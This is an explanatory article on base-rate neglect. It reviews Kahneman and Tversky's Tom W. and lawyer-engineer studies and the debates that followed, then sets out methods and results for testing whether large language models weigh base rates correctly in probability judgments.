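# Base-rate neglect in language model probability estimates

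## The Tom W. study and what it showed about people

Base-rate neglect is the tendency to give too little weight to how common an outcome is in the relevant group when judging how probable it is in a particular case. If 3% of graduate students study library science, the base rate for library science is 3%, and it still matters after someone describes a particular student as quiet and bookish. Psychologists have studied this tendency in people since the early 1970s. Researchers now ask whether large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, show it too when they estimate the probability that a person has a certain occupation or that a future event will happen.

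The best-known demonstration of base-rate neglect concerns a student called Tom W. and comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), they argued that people predict by representativeness, meaning that they choose the outcome that most resembles the evidence. Resemblance is often a good guide, but it takes no account of how common each outcome is or how reliable the evidence is, so people who rely on it alone will sometimes be badly wrong.

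### The experiment

Three separate groups took part. One group of 69 people guessed what percentage of first-year graduate students in the United States were enrolled in each of nine fields, and their average guesses serve as the base rates. Another 65 people read a personality sketch of Tom W. and ranked the fields by how similar he was to the typical graduate student in each. The sketch describes a highly intelligent man who lacks real creativity and needs order and tidy systems. His writing is dull and mechanical apart from some corny puns and occasional flashes of science-fiction imagination. He has little sympathy for other people but a deep moral sense.

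The prediction group was 114 graduate students in psychology at three major American universities. They read the same sketch and learned that a psychologist had written it during Tom's last year of high school, based on projective tests, which ask a person to interpret ambiguous material such as inkblots. They then ranked the nine fields by the probability that Tom was now a student in each. They received no enrolment figures, but Kahneman and Tversky assumed they knew that humanities and education were much larger than computer science.

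| Field | Guessed base rate | Average similarity rank | Average probability rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Engineering | 9% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Business administration | 15% | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Physical and life sciences | 12% | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Library science | 3% | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Law | 9% | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Medicine | 8% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Humanities and education | 20% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
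| Social science and social work | 17% | 8.2 | 8.0 |

A rank of 1 means most similar or most probable. The two columns of ranks are nearly the same, with a correlation of .97, where 1 would be a perfect match. The probability ranking had a correlation of −.65 with the base rates, so the fields ranked as most probable tended to be small. But the fields most similar to this sketch also tended to be small (the averages in the table give a correlation of about −.6 between similarity and field size), so people who ranked by similarity alone would have produced a correlation close to −.65 without any bias against large fields.

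More than 95% of the prediction group thought Tom W. was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities and education, although the base-rate group estimated that humanities and education was about three times as large a field.

### When following similarity is correct

Whether those students made a mistake depends on how much the sketch ought to count. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use here in its odds form:

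posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare two hypotheses before the evidence comes in. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the first hypothesis is true than if the second is. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which compare the hypotheses after the evidence comes in. The guessed base rates are 7% for computer science and 20% for humanities and education, so the prior odds are 7 to 20. If the sketch fits computer scientists four times as often as it fits humanities students, the posterior odds are 28 to 20, and computer science is the better guess. If it fits computer scientists only twice as often, the posterior odds are 14 to 20, and humanities is the better guess even though Tom sounds more like a computer scientist.

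The break-even point is 20 divided by 7, a little under 3. Other pairs in the table require a higher ratio. On average, the prediction group ranked library science above social science, which would be justified only if the sketch were nearly six times as typical of librarians as of social scientists.

So a ranking that follows similarity may be good Bayesian reasoning. *Fact Sheet Research on Bayesian Decision Theory* (2014) defends the participants by suggesting that they might have thought the sketch was strong enough evidence to overcome odds of 3 to 1, and that the similarity rankings are some evidence that they did. On this view, saying that they should have distrusted a projective test is different from saying that they neglected the base rate, because a person can overrate evidence and still combine it correctly with the prior.

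Kahneman and Tversky recognized that an accurate and telling description could outweigh the prior odds, so they asked the prediction group afterwards how often people would pick the right field on the basis of projective tests. The median answer was 23%. Guessing "humanities and education" for every student would be right 20% of the time if the guessed base rates are accurate. By their own estimate, then, the students in the prediction group should have let such a sketch change their predictions very little. This is a strong reply, though the question was about projective tests in general and Tom's sketch is unusually pointed.

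A follow-up study gave further evidence against the defence. Participants read five sketches of ninth-grade boys, supposedly written by a counsellor after an interview, and ranked the same nine fields for each boy. One group of 55 read that such predictions were about 55% accurate, and another group of 50 read that they were about 27% accurate. Under Bayes' rule, people who expect less accuracy should stay closer to the base rates. Participants did notice the warning, since average confidence in the first choice was .56 in the low-accuracy group and .70 in the other. Yet the rankings hardly differed. Their average correlation with the base rates was .16 in the low-accuracy group and .13 in the high-accuracy group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

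The participants did know something about the sizes of the fields. When the experimenters asked about another student, Don, without describing him, the correlation between the probability ranking and the base rates rose to .74.

### Lawyers and engineers

The likelihood ratio can't be determined from rankings, so one could still defend the participants by supposing that it was large. The next experiment in the 1973 paper rules out this defense. Participants read that psychologists had interviewed 100 successful professionals and written a short description of each, and that the five descriptions on their forms had been chosen at random from the hundred. The researchers told 85 participants that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that it had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone read the same five descriptions and gave a probability, from 0 to 100%, that each man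 was an engineer. One of the men was Jack, a conservative and careful father of four who likes carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

The likelihood ratio for the description of Jack is the same for both groups, so it cancels when one divides the posterior odds of one group by those of the other. The result is 70/30 divided by 30/70, or 5.44, no matter how strongly the description points to engineering. If a description leads people to say 50% when there are 30 engineers, it should lead them to say about 84% when there are 70.

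The average answers were 50% and 55%, a difference that was statistically reliable but much too small. When the form offered no description, the median answers were 30% and 70%, which were exactly right. The most telling description, which the experimenters wrote to carry no information about profession, presented Dick as thirty, married, able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. Its likelihood ratio should be about 1, which leaves the odds unchanged, yet the median answer was 50% in both groups. The uninformative description led people to drop the base rate, which they would have used if they had been given no description.

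Representativeness also affects numerical predictions. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to predict students' grade averages from percentile scores. One group read that the scores measured grades themselves, and another that they came from an unreliable test of mental concentration. Predictions based on an unreliable score should be closer to the average, but the two groups' predictions were equally extreme. Kahneman and Tversky expected base rates to matter more where no clear stereotype goes with each outcome, as when guessing who will win a fellowship, and expected very extreme base rates to have some effect even against a strong stereotype.

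### The dispute

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has been the most persistent critic of the finding. One of his objections is that a base rate is relevant to a case only if the case is something like a random draw from the group, which is often not true in ordinary life. *Presentation and Content* (Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank, 1988) gives the example of guessing the profession of a fifty-year-old man at a dean's birthday party, where national figures on occupations would be a poor place to start. The objection applies with some force to Tom W., because participants were told only that he was now a graduate student, not how he had been chosen. The instructions in the lawyer-engineer study did claim a random draw, but the experimenters had written the descriptions to fit stereotypes, and participants may have suspected this.

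Gigerenzer and colleagues therefore repeated the lawyer-engineer experiment with 97 students at the University of Constance. About half read, as in 1973, that the descriptions had been selected at random. The rest each watched an experimenter take ten sheets of paper marked E or L in the stated proportion, fold them and shake them in an urn, and then drew one themselves. (Every sheet in an urn carried the same description, so that all the students would judge the same six men. Students drew only once from each urn, so they could not notice this.) The estimates of the two base-rate groups differed by an average of 9.8 percentage points with the written assurance alone and 17.3 with the visible draw. On an index where 0 is complete neglect and 1 is agreement with Bayes' rule, use of the base rate rose from .35 to .63 overall, and from almost 0 to .56 for Dick.

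Even the written version produced about twice the effect of the original. Gigerenzer and colleagues attributed this to their descriptions, most of which came from friends of real engineers and lawyers and were less stereotyped. They calculated that if a description fits 70% of engineers and 40% of lawyers, increasing the number of engineers in a group of 100 from 30 to 70 should raise the estimated probability that the person is an engineer from 43% to 80%. If the description fits 95% of engineers and 3% of lawyers, the same change should raise the estimate only from 93% to 99%. With extreme descriptions, a perfect Bayesian and someone who ignores base rates give almost the same answers, so a small average effect is partly to be expected. This does not explain the result for Dick, whose description was as bland as the experimenters could make it.

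A second experiment used a problem familiar to German students who followed football. The students learned how many of its 34 games a team had won in a season (10, for example) and the half-time score of one game picked at random, then estimated the probability that the team had won that game. Gigerenzer and colleagues could not distinguish the answers from Bayesian ones. However, they had no independent measure of how much a half-time lead should count, so they could test how the answers changed with the base rate but not whether each estimate was correct.

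The other objection concerns the use of percentages instead of natural frequencies, which are counts of cases. Imagine 1,000 graduate students, of whom 70 study computer science and 200 study humanities or education. The sketch fits 28 of the 70 and 20 of the 200. Someone who fits the sketch is now plainly more likely to study computer science, by the same 28 to 20 as before. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) found that people given problems in this form reached the exact answer by Bayesian reasoning about half the time. On a medical diagnosis problem, Cosmides and Tooby (1996) got correct answers from 76% of participants with frequency wording and from 92% in their best condition. These effects are large, but the format also removes a step, because the 28 already includes the base rate and the reader has nothing left to multiply. Good performance with counts shows that people can follow the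 logic, but it is weaker evidence of what they do with a percentage and a character sketch.

Koehler (1996) reviewed the research in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* and concluded that "we have been oversold" on the fallacy. Koehler argued that people almost always use base rates to some degree, and use them more when they have learned them from experience, when the problem gives frequencies, and when the base rate is reliable and more informative than the description. Koehler also questioned whether experimenters were justified in marking answers wrong, since few real tasks fit the assumptions of the textbook rule and people may have goals besides accuracy.

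Part of this disagreement is about what "neglect" means. The five-point difference in the 1973 data was evidence that people made some use of the base rate. If "neglect" means giving the base rate too little weight rather than none, Koehler's summary is compatible with Kahneman and Tversky's numbers. The commentary *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996) called Koehler's critique persuasive but possibly overstated, and defended Bayes' rule as a useful standard. Koehler's reply to commentators, *Issues for the next generation of base rate research*, reported agreement that simple conclusions about a general fallacy were inappropriate and that the useful question was when people give base rates more or less weight.

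### What survives

Nearly all the classic number problems combined very low base rates with very accurate evidence. Stengård, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, tested people across a much wider range and still found the patterns that earlier researchers had taken as signs of neglect. But one group of participants almost entirely ignored the base rate and another almost entirely accounted for it, so an average over all participants describes hardly any of them. A weighted sum of the numbers in the problem best described the first group's answers, and Bayes' rule best described the second group's.

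In the experiment reported in *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024), which used abstract problems with varied numbers, participants on average gave the base rate too little weight. The mean weight was about 0.45, where 1 is correct and 0 is complete neglect. About 12% of the answers agreed with Bayes' rule, and 5% ignored the base rate completely. Complete neglect was more common in an older study of the taxicab problem, a story about a witness who names the colour of a cab. About 36% of participants in that study ignored the base rate, and around 10% gave the Bayesian answer. The 2024 paper suggests that its abstract wording, with no story attached, is one reason it found less neglect.

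People also make what looks like the opposite mistake, which psychologists call conservatism. In some experiments they move too little from the prior when they receive new evidence. Bordalo and colleagues point out in *How People Use Statistics* that both errors occur in problems that state every number needed for the right answer, and that the error can change from one version of a problem to the next. Shavit (2026) cautions in *Two base rates, two weights* that the behaviour alone does not show its cause, because someone who moves too little may be giving the prior too much weight or the evidence too little.

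The strong claim, that a description makes people ignore the base rate, holds for some people and some problems but not as a general rule. The weaker claim, that people who have both a base rate and evidence about the case tend, on average, to give the base rate less weight than Bayes' rule requires, has held up well, though the size of the effect varies greatly with the person and the presentation. Most of the support for it comes from experiments that state the base rate, and Tom W. has had less direct scrutiny. *Reply to PCIRR decision letter reviews #609*, which concerns a planned replication of all seven studies in the 1973 paper with 800 participants, says that much of the literature had concentrated on the lawyer-engineer design and that the replication team knew of no earlier attempt to repeat the whole set. The Tom W. ranking is good evidence that people order occupations by similarity,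 but weaker evidence that they were wrong to do so, because nobody measured how many times better the sketch fitted a computer scientist than people in other occupations.

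## How to tell whether a model is using base rates

Suppose a language model reads a description of a student and gives a 50% chance that he studies library science, a field with 3% of students. This answer alone doesn't establish base-rate neglect. The model may have judged the description to be very strong evidence, and a likelihood ratio of about 32 would make 50% correct. It may have the wrong figure for the size of the field, or have the right figure and give it too little weight. Or it may have set up the calculation properly and made an arithmetic error. For this reason, Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, warn against judging models by accuracy alone.

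A model can fail to recall a base rate or fail to combine it with the evidence, and the two errors have different remedies. If the description is four times as probable for a library student as for other students, and the base rate is 3%, the correct answer is 11%. A model that recalls the base rate as 20% and applies Bayes' rule correctly will answer 50%. A model that recalls the correct base rate but doesn't use it will answer 80%. Stating the base rate in the prompt should fix the first error but not the second.

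A model may also recall a base rate correctly in one setting and not in another. When Li and Rui asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, for the prior probability that a graduate student was in agricultural and veterinary science, it gave 2% to 4%. When they had it work through Bayes' rule for a student who seemed to fit that field, it used priors of 10% to 30%. So a model that gives the correct base rate when asked separately may not have used that figure in its judgment.

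Researchers have four tests for separating these explanations. They differ mainly in what the experimenter has to know beforehand.

### Changing the base rate

The odds-ratio test is the comparison behind the lawyer-engineer experiment, which paired each description with two different base rates. The likelihood ratio is the same in both versions, so it cancels when one divides the posterior odds in one version by those in the other:

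ratio of the posterior odds = ratio of the prior odds

Li and Rui applied this to a description of a man called Jason, supposedly drawn at random from descriptions of 100 professors of computer science and the humanities. In one version, 25 of the professors were computer scientists, so the prior odds that Jason was one were 1 to 3. In the other version, 75 were, so the prior odds were 3 to 1. The odds a model gives should therefore be 9 times as high in the second version, whatever the description says.

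| Answer when the base rate is 25% | Answer required when it is 75% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 25% | 75% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 97.3% |
| 95% | 99.4% |

A ratio of 1 means the base rate had no effect, and a ratio between 1 and 9 means it had too little.

The test doesn't measure whether either answer is correct. A model that gives the description far too much weight can still pass, as long as it gives it the same weight in both versions. Passing also shows only that the model uses a base rate stated in its prompt, not whether it would recall one unaided.

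A model can also fail the test for reasons other than base-rate neglect. Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022), in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, point out that experimenters usually assume a person's prior equals the stated base rate. Someone who doubts that figure can appear to neglect it while reasoning well from a different one, and the same could be true of a model. Rounding can also distort the result when answers are close to 0% or 100%. If a model answers 95% in one version and rounds 99.4% down to 99% in the other, the ratio of the odds falls from 9 to 5.2. Descriptions that keep the answers near the middle of the scale are a better test.

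### Estimating the weight on the prior

With many problems instead of two, a researcher can estimate how much the prior counts. The usual method comes from the economist David Grether. Grether (1980), in *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model*, set out to test the psychologists' claim that people ignore base rates, using a more general model that contains Bayes' rule as a special case. In logarithms it is a straight-line equation:

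log posterior odds = a + b × log likelihood ratio + c × log prior odds

The constant a measures any general lean towards one answer, b is the evidence weight, and c is the prior weight. Bayes' rule requires a = 0 and b = c = 1. Base-rate neglect means c is below 1. Conservatism, in the sense of underusing the evidence, means b is below 1, and a judge can show both.

The next table gives the answers for a likelihood ratio of 6, assuming the judge weighs the evidence correctly. A prior weight of 0.5 means taking the square root of the prior odds, so odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 3.

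| Base rate | Prior weight 1 | Prior weight 0.5 | Prior weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 67% | 86% |
| 50% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| 90% | 98% | 95% | 86% |

Problems with a base rate of 50% can't reveal neglect, because the prior odds are 1, their logarithm is zero, and the prior weight makes no difference. The odds-ratio test also measures the prior weight, using two problems. If the odds should rise ninefold between them but only triple, the prior weight is 0.5.

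One problem isn't enough to determine the weights. An answer of 67% in the first row could come from a judge with a prior weight of 0.5, or from one who uses the prior fully and has an evidence weight of 1.6. Howe and colleagues note that the two explanations can't be separated mathematically with one prior and one piece of data. The problems therefore have to vary the base rate and the strength of the evidence independently.

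The regression also needs a likelihood ratio for every problem. This is easy to get when the problem is about coloured balls in an urn or states how often a witness is right, but nobody knows it for a character sketch. Some studies fill gaps by asking the judge, which can introduce measurement error. If the prior in the regression is a noisy measurement of the one the judge used, its estimated weight shrinks towards zero. When the noise has the same variance as the true log prior odds, a perfect Bayesian would appear to have a prior weight of about 0.5. Experimenters who also know the true base rate can correct for this. Chan, Charness and colleagues (2024) knew it in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* because they showed people the base rate as the share of white squares in a grid and asked what share they had seen.

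Their result also suggests that the prior weight is not a fixed trait. People gave the prior less weight when they saw a grid for a quarter of a second than when they had up to 30 seconds to count. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar shift in an arithmetic task, where a model gave its earlier answer more weight when a suggested value came from a user than when the same value came from a software tool. A Bayesian who trusted one source more would change the likelihood ratio and leave the prior weight at 1.

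Regressions on language models usually pool many answers from the same models and problems. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) fits such a regression and cautions that the answers are not independent, so its coefficients summarize the pooled data. As with people, a coefficient of 0.5 might be the average of some judges at 1 and others at 0.

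Arithmetic errors distort the estimate less if they go equally often in both directions, because they then add scatter without lowering the weight. Reading the model's working also helps. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) did this in *From Prompts to Posteriors* with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On problems with exact solutions, the models had set up Bayes' rule correctly, and the remaining errors were numerical.

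### Comparing probabilities with similarity

The Tom W. design compares probability rankings with similarity rankings and base rates, and it needs no figures in the problem. Of the four designs, it is the closest to ordinary use, where someone describes a person and the model has to supply the base rates itself. Li and Rui adapted it by asking models about a man called Adam and three fields of graduate study. They wrote the description to fit agricultural and veterinary science, the field to which the models had given the smallest prior. They then calculated how closely the probabilities followed the priors and how closely they followed similarity ratings.

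As with Tom W., we would expect probability estimates to correlate strongly with similarity both for a judge who ignores base rates and for a good Bayesian with strong evidence. Suppose agriculture has 3% of students, business 20% and computer science 13%, and the description fits 60% of agriculture students, 2% of business students and 10% of computer science students. Multiplying each base rate by its fit gives 1.8%, 0.4% and 1.3% of all students, so the correct ranking is agriculture, computer science, business, the same as the ranking by similarity. If the description instead fits 60%, 20% and 25%, the ranking by similarity stays the same, but the products are 1.8%, 4% and 3.25%, so the correct ranking is reversed.

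The correlation can't distinguish these cases. It also doesn't measure the size of an error, since a model could halve the weight it gives base rates without changing how it ranks the fields. And as with Tom W., a description that fits a small field builds in a negative correlation with base rates. A better design would include pairs of fields equally similar to the description but very different in size. If the model gives both fields in a pair the same probability, the case for neglect is much stronger.

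The number of fields also matters. Li and Rui asked about three fields alone, in pairs and all together, which produced twelve sets of averages for each model. Because all twelve sets came from the same three fields and one description, a very high correlation could reflect peculiarities of that example.

### Checking a model against its own numbers

In the self-consistency test, the experimenter asks the model for the prior probability of the hypothesis and for the missing likelihoods, which are the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and its probability if the hypothesis is false. The experimenter then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior these answers imply and compares it with the posterior the model gives. This method doesn't require knowing the true answer, so it can in principle be applied to anything, including events that haven't happened yet.

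Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, compared the probabilities given by GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with those implied by the models' own estimates. In one example, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models gave the probability that the man was the doctor, then gave it again after learning that he (or, in other sessions, she) had recently performed surgery. They also estimated what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. In at least 99% of trials, they put the figure for nurses at exactly 0%. This makes the likelihood ratio infinite and implies a 100% probability that the person who performed surgery is the doctor, so even a sensible-sounding 95% counted as a deviation. The example also can't detect base-rate neglect, because someone who ignored the prior would arrive at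 100% too.

A deeper problem with asking for likelihoods is that the model may answer with another rating of similarity. In Li and Rui's study, the models' estimates of how probable the description was for a student in each field correlated at .92 to .98 with their similarity ratings. Li and Rui calculated likelihood ratios near 1 from the models' answers and concluded that the description was uninformative, so the posteriors should have stayed close to the priors.

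GPT-4o's averages give reason to doubt that conclusion. Bayes' rule requires an overall probability of the evidence, which is

P(evidence) = P(evidence if true) × P(true) + P(evidence if false) × P(false)

The proportion of graduate students who fit the description is the same whichever field the question asks about. When the question was about agriculture, GPT-4o gave a prior of 2% and likelihoods of 81% for agriculture students and 75% for other students, which imply that the description fits 75% of all students. Its answers about computer science imply 32%, and those about business imply 16%. No single population could produce all three figures, so a likelihood ratio calculated from these answers is not a sound standard for judging the model's posterior.

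Developers of forecasting systems have met the same difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that updates its forecasts with an explicit version of Bayes' rule. When its developers asked a model directly for the log of the likelihood ratio, the values were inflated and often had the wrong sign, so evidence for an event counted against it. They got better results by asking how typical the evidence would be under each outcome, on a scale from 0 to 10. They reasonably describe these scores as substitutes for likelihoods, but a typicality score is very close to a similarity rating.

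If a model's stated prior, likelihoods and posterior are inconsistent, at least one of them is wrong, but the inconsistency doesn't show which. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found that models' non-Bayesian updates often led to better performance than exact Bayesian calculation from the models' own beliefs. The stated posterior may therefore be better than the stated prior and likelihoods. Consistent answers can also be inaccurate, because a model can apply Bayes' rule correctly to a bad prior and a bad likelihood.

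Some self-consistency tests do not measure base-rate neglect. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) subtracted a model's log prior odds from its log posterior odds and compared the difference with the log likelihood ratio. The subtraction fixes the prior's weight at 1, so the slope they report is closer to an evidence weight. They found a slope below 1 in every model, which points to conservatism.

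### How the question is put

All four tests require a probability from the model, which can be a stated probability or a token probability. A stated probability is the number the model writes in its answer. A token probability is the chance it assigns internally to a particular next word or part of a word, such as "engineer" after "Jason is an". Stated probabilities are available for any model and let it reason before answering. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) cites evidence that they are often better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained to follow instructions, but *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review that found stated confidence less reliable and more prone to overconfidence. Neither measure is clearly better across models and tasks.

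Another drawback of token probabilities is that they reflect wording. A model may assign a low probability to a phrase because people seldom write it, even if its confidence in the fact is high. Imran and colleagues, who used token probabilities, say it is unclear whether they represent the beliefs that guide a model's actions. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for studying models that defer too much to users, treats stated probabilities as outputs and makes no claim about internal states. That is enough for most purposes, since people who ask a model for a forecast rely on the number it gives.

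Researchers can also infer a model's prior without asking for it. The method in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) takes token probabilities under many pieces of evidence, subtracts the assumed effect of each piece, and treats what the results have in common as the prior. But the method assumes the model gives its prior full weight. If a model halved its log prior odds whenever it saw evidence, the method would infer a weaker prior and miss the neglect.

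Models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different numbers. According to *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, the variation is largest for mid-range probabilities and smaller near 0 and 100%, as it is in people. Li and Rui repeated each question until they could be 99% confident that the average was close to its long-run value. An average can still hide a mixture of different answers, whether they come from one model or several.

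Answers of exactly 0 or 100% cause a separate problem, because their log odds are infinite. Analysts often replace them with a value just inside the limit. Replacing 100% with 99% gives odds of 99 to 1, but replacing it with 99.9999% gives odds of about a million to 1, and a few values that extreme can dominate a regression. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) examines whether asking differently, such as having the model offer several candidate estimates with weights, affects how often answers of 0 or 100% occur.

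The order of the questions can also change the result. When Vitali and Banaji asked for the likelihoods first, all 210 of Claude's posteriors were 100%. The statement that no nurses perform surgery was then already in the conversation. When they asked for the likelihoods last, the median posterior was 95%. People showed a smaller order effect on the same problem. In an urn experiment by Howe and colleagues, asking people for their prior first did not substantially change their posteriors.

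A model generally looks more coherent when it is asked all the questions in one conversation. Filbry and colleagues asked for the probabilities of related events, such as an event and its opposite, and checked whether the answers followed the basic rules of probability. When the questions were asked in separate conversations, more than half of the sets of answers broke the rule being tested, for nearly every combination of model and rule. Within one conversation, the rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 10%. Using a single conversation tests whether a model can make its numbers agree when it can see them all, while using separate conversations is closer to what happens when a user asks only for the final probability.

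A model may answer a famous problem correctly because it learned the answer from its training data. Textbooks and websites have repeated Kahneman and Tversky's problems for decades. Labels can also be misleading. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) uses the label "Base rate neglect" for the well-known question about Linda, which asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The question gives no base rate, and the correct answer follows from the second group being part of the first.

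Li and Rui wrote new descriptions for Jason and Adam, although the Jason problem keeps the recognizable structure of the lawyer-engineer study. Filbry and colleagues generated fictional classes of protein for each test, with invented names and random probabilities. A model can't have memorized the answers to these tests, but it may still have learned that a problem full of explicit probabilities calls for Bayes' rule. Success on them is therefore weak evidence that the model will use base rates when a prompt contains only a description of a person.

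### What the response format can hide

Shavit argues that there are two base rates to neglect, and that the form of the answer determines which error a study can detect. The argument starts from Bayes' rule in its ordinary form:

P(outcome given cue) = P(cue given outcome) × P(outcome) ÷ P(cue)

A cue is any piece of evidence, such as a trait in a description. To find the probability of an outcome given a cue, Bayes' rule takes how often the cue appears when the outcome occurs, multiplies by how common the outcome is, and divides by how common the cue is. Shavit gives the multiplication and the division separate weights, where 1 means the judge applies the step fully and 0 means the judge skips it. Classic base-rate neglect is a low weight on the frequency of the outcome. A low weight on the frequency of the cue makes common cues seem more informative than they are.

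For example, suppose 10% of a group are engineers, and 80% of the engineers like puzzles, compared with 40% of the whole group. Only 8% of the engineers restore old radios, compared with 4% of the whole group. A person with either trait has a 20% chance of being an engineer. A judge who forgot to divide by the frequency of the trait would get 8% for puzzles and 0.8% for radios, and would think that liking puzzles was ten times as strong a sign.

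When a judge chooses between outcomes for one person, each outcome is divided by the same number, so the division doesn't affect the choice. Ranking nine fields for Tom W. therefore gives no information about this error. Rating one outcome on its own can reveal it, as can choosing between two people with different traits. Shavit developed the model for people who learn from experience, and its prediction that the two weights can be separated in their judgments is still untested. But the algebra applies to any judge, including a language model.

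Analysing ratings as probabilities instead of odds can make a judge seem to underuse base rates. Take a description that fits 80% of engineers and 20% of everyone else. When the share of engineers rises from 25% to 75%, the correct answer rises from 57% to 92%. A regression of the log of the answer on the log of the base rate would give a prior weight of only 0.44, even though the judge has made no mistake. This happens because the regression omits the share of people who fit the description, which rises from 35% to 65% as the share of engineers grows. In odds, the base rate goes from 1 to 3 up to 3 to 1, and the correct answer goes from 4 to 3 up to 12 to 1, so both rise by a factor of 9.

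Working in odds prevents a competent judge from being wrongly accused of neglecting the outcome's base rate, but it hides errors about the cue's frequency. A response form that makes the alternatives add up to 100%, as Vitali and Banaji's did, hides them too. To look for those errors in a language model, an experimenter would have to ask for each probability separately and vary how common the cue is.

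## Problems that state the base rate and the strength of the evidence

A problem that states both the base rate and the strength of the evidence has one correct answer, so researchers can check a model's estimate without guessing what base rate it used or how much weight it gave the evidence. The best-known example is about breast cancer screening. In the usual version, 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. The question is how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer.

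Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the other 990, about 95 test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive, or 7.8%, have cancer. In odds, the prior is 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 9.6%, or 8.3, so the posterior odds are 8.3 to 99.

The problem is useful for diagnosis because different mistakes lead to different answers.

| Answer | How someone could arrive at it |
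|---|---|
| 1% | Repeating the base rate and ignoring the test |
| 7.8% | Bayes' rule |
| 46% | Giving the base rate half its proper weight |
| 80% | Repeating the share of women with cancer who test positive |
| 89% | Using the likelihood ratio and ignoring the base rate |

An answer of 80% to the cancer problem gives the probability of a positive test given cancer instead of the probability of cancer given a positive test. In the usual form of the taxicab problem, 15% of a city's cabs are blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. The correct answer is 41%. Confusing the two conditional probabilities and ignoring the base rate completely both give 80%, so the taxicab problem can't be used to distinguish these mistakes.

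### Early chatbots

Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, gave a mammography problem to ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 and to Google's chatbot Bard in March 2023. They repeated the test in August and added GPT-4. GPT-3.5 used Bayes' rule correctly in March but got the problem wrong in August, while Bard got it wrong in March and right in August. GPT-4 got it right on its one attempt. The researchers began the prompts by asking the model to imagine being a human without reference materials and telling it that guesses were acceptable, which may have encouraged human-like mistakes.

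Bard's wrong answer in March was the base rate itself. That is the opposite of base-rate neglect, since it leaves out the test result.

In another version, Talboy and Fuller removed the numbers from the prompt but still asked for a number. Both GPT models answered 10%, which the paper describes as the incidence of the disease, and Bard answered 80%, the share of women with cancer who test positive. The paper gives the correct answer as 7.7%, but that is inconsistent with a base rate of 10%, because a positive result on any useful test raises the probability above the base rate. An answer of 7.7% is close to correct for a base rate of 1%. Bard may have confused the probability of a positive result given cancer with the probability of cancer given a positive result, but the GPT models' mistake is unclear.

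Other early tests also found errors that don't resemble the human ones. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models twelve reasoning problems, ten times each. One was a medical problem about AIDS that psychologists use to study the same confusion between two conditional probabilities. Across all twelve, GPT-4 reached the right answer by sound reasoning 69% of the time. Mistakes typical of people made up 4% of GPT-4's answers and 22% of GPT-3.5's, while other mistakes made up 15% and 44%. Models also gave different answers to the same problem on different runs. These totals cover several types of puzzle and don't give a rate of base-rate neglect, but they are a good reason not to assume that every wrong answer is an instance of it.

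### Knowing the rule and using it

A model that can apply Bayes' rule to symbols might still fail to apply it to a story. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Will the Real Linda Please Stand up...to Large Language Models?* with ReHeAT, a set of 202 questions about six errors that psychologists attribute to representativeness. They took 49 questions directly from earlier research and adapted the other 153. The reported percentages imply that 47 of the questions were about base rates.

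They also wrote an abstract question for each type of error. The one for base rates describes an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a test that is right 99% of the time, whether or not the event has occurred. It asks whether the probability of the event after a positive result is above or below 50%. The correct probability is about 1%. A third version uses the same numbers for a disease and a medical test.

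| Model | Abstract question | Same numbers, as a disease | Base-rate questions in ReHeAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Right | Right | 34% right |
| GPT-3.5 | Right | Wrong | 32% right |
| LLaMA 2 70B | Right | Wrong | 23% right |
| PaLM 2 | Right | Right | 19% right |

Wang and colleagues concluded that the models had the relevant statistical knowledge but failed to use it. A reminder to take the base rate into account raised GPT-4's score to 53%, which supports this conclusion, but it lowered LLaMA 2's score.

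The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is thin because it comes from a single abstract question with two possible answers. The models were also sensitive to wording. GPT-3.5 failed the disease version in the table but correctly answered a shorter version of the same problem in the main set.

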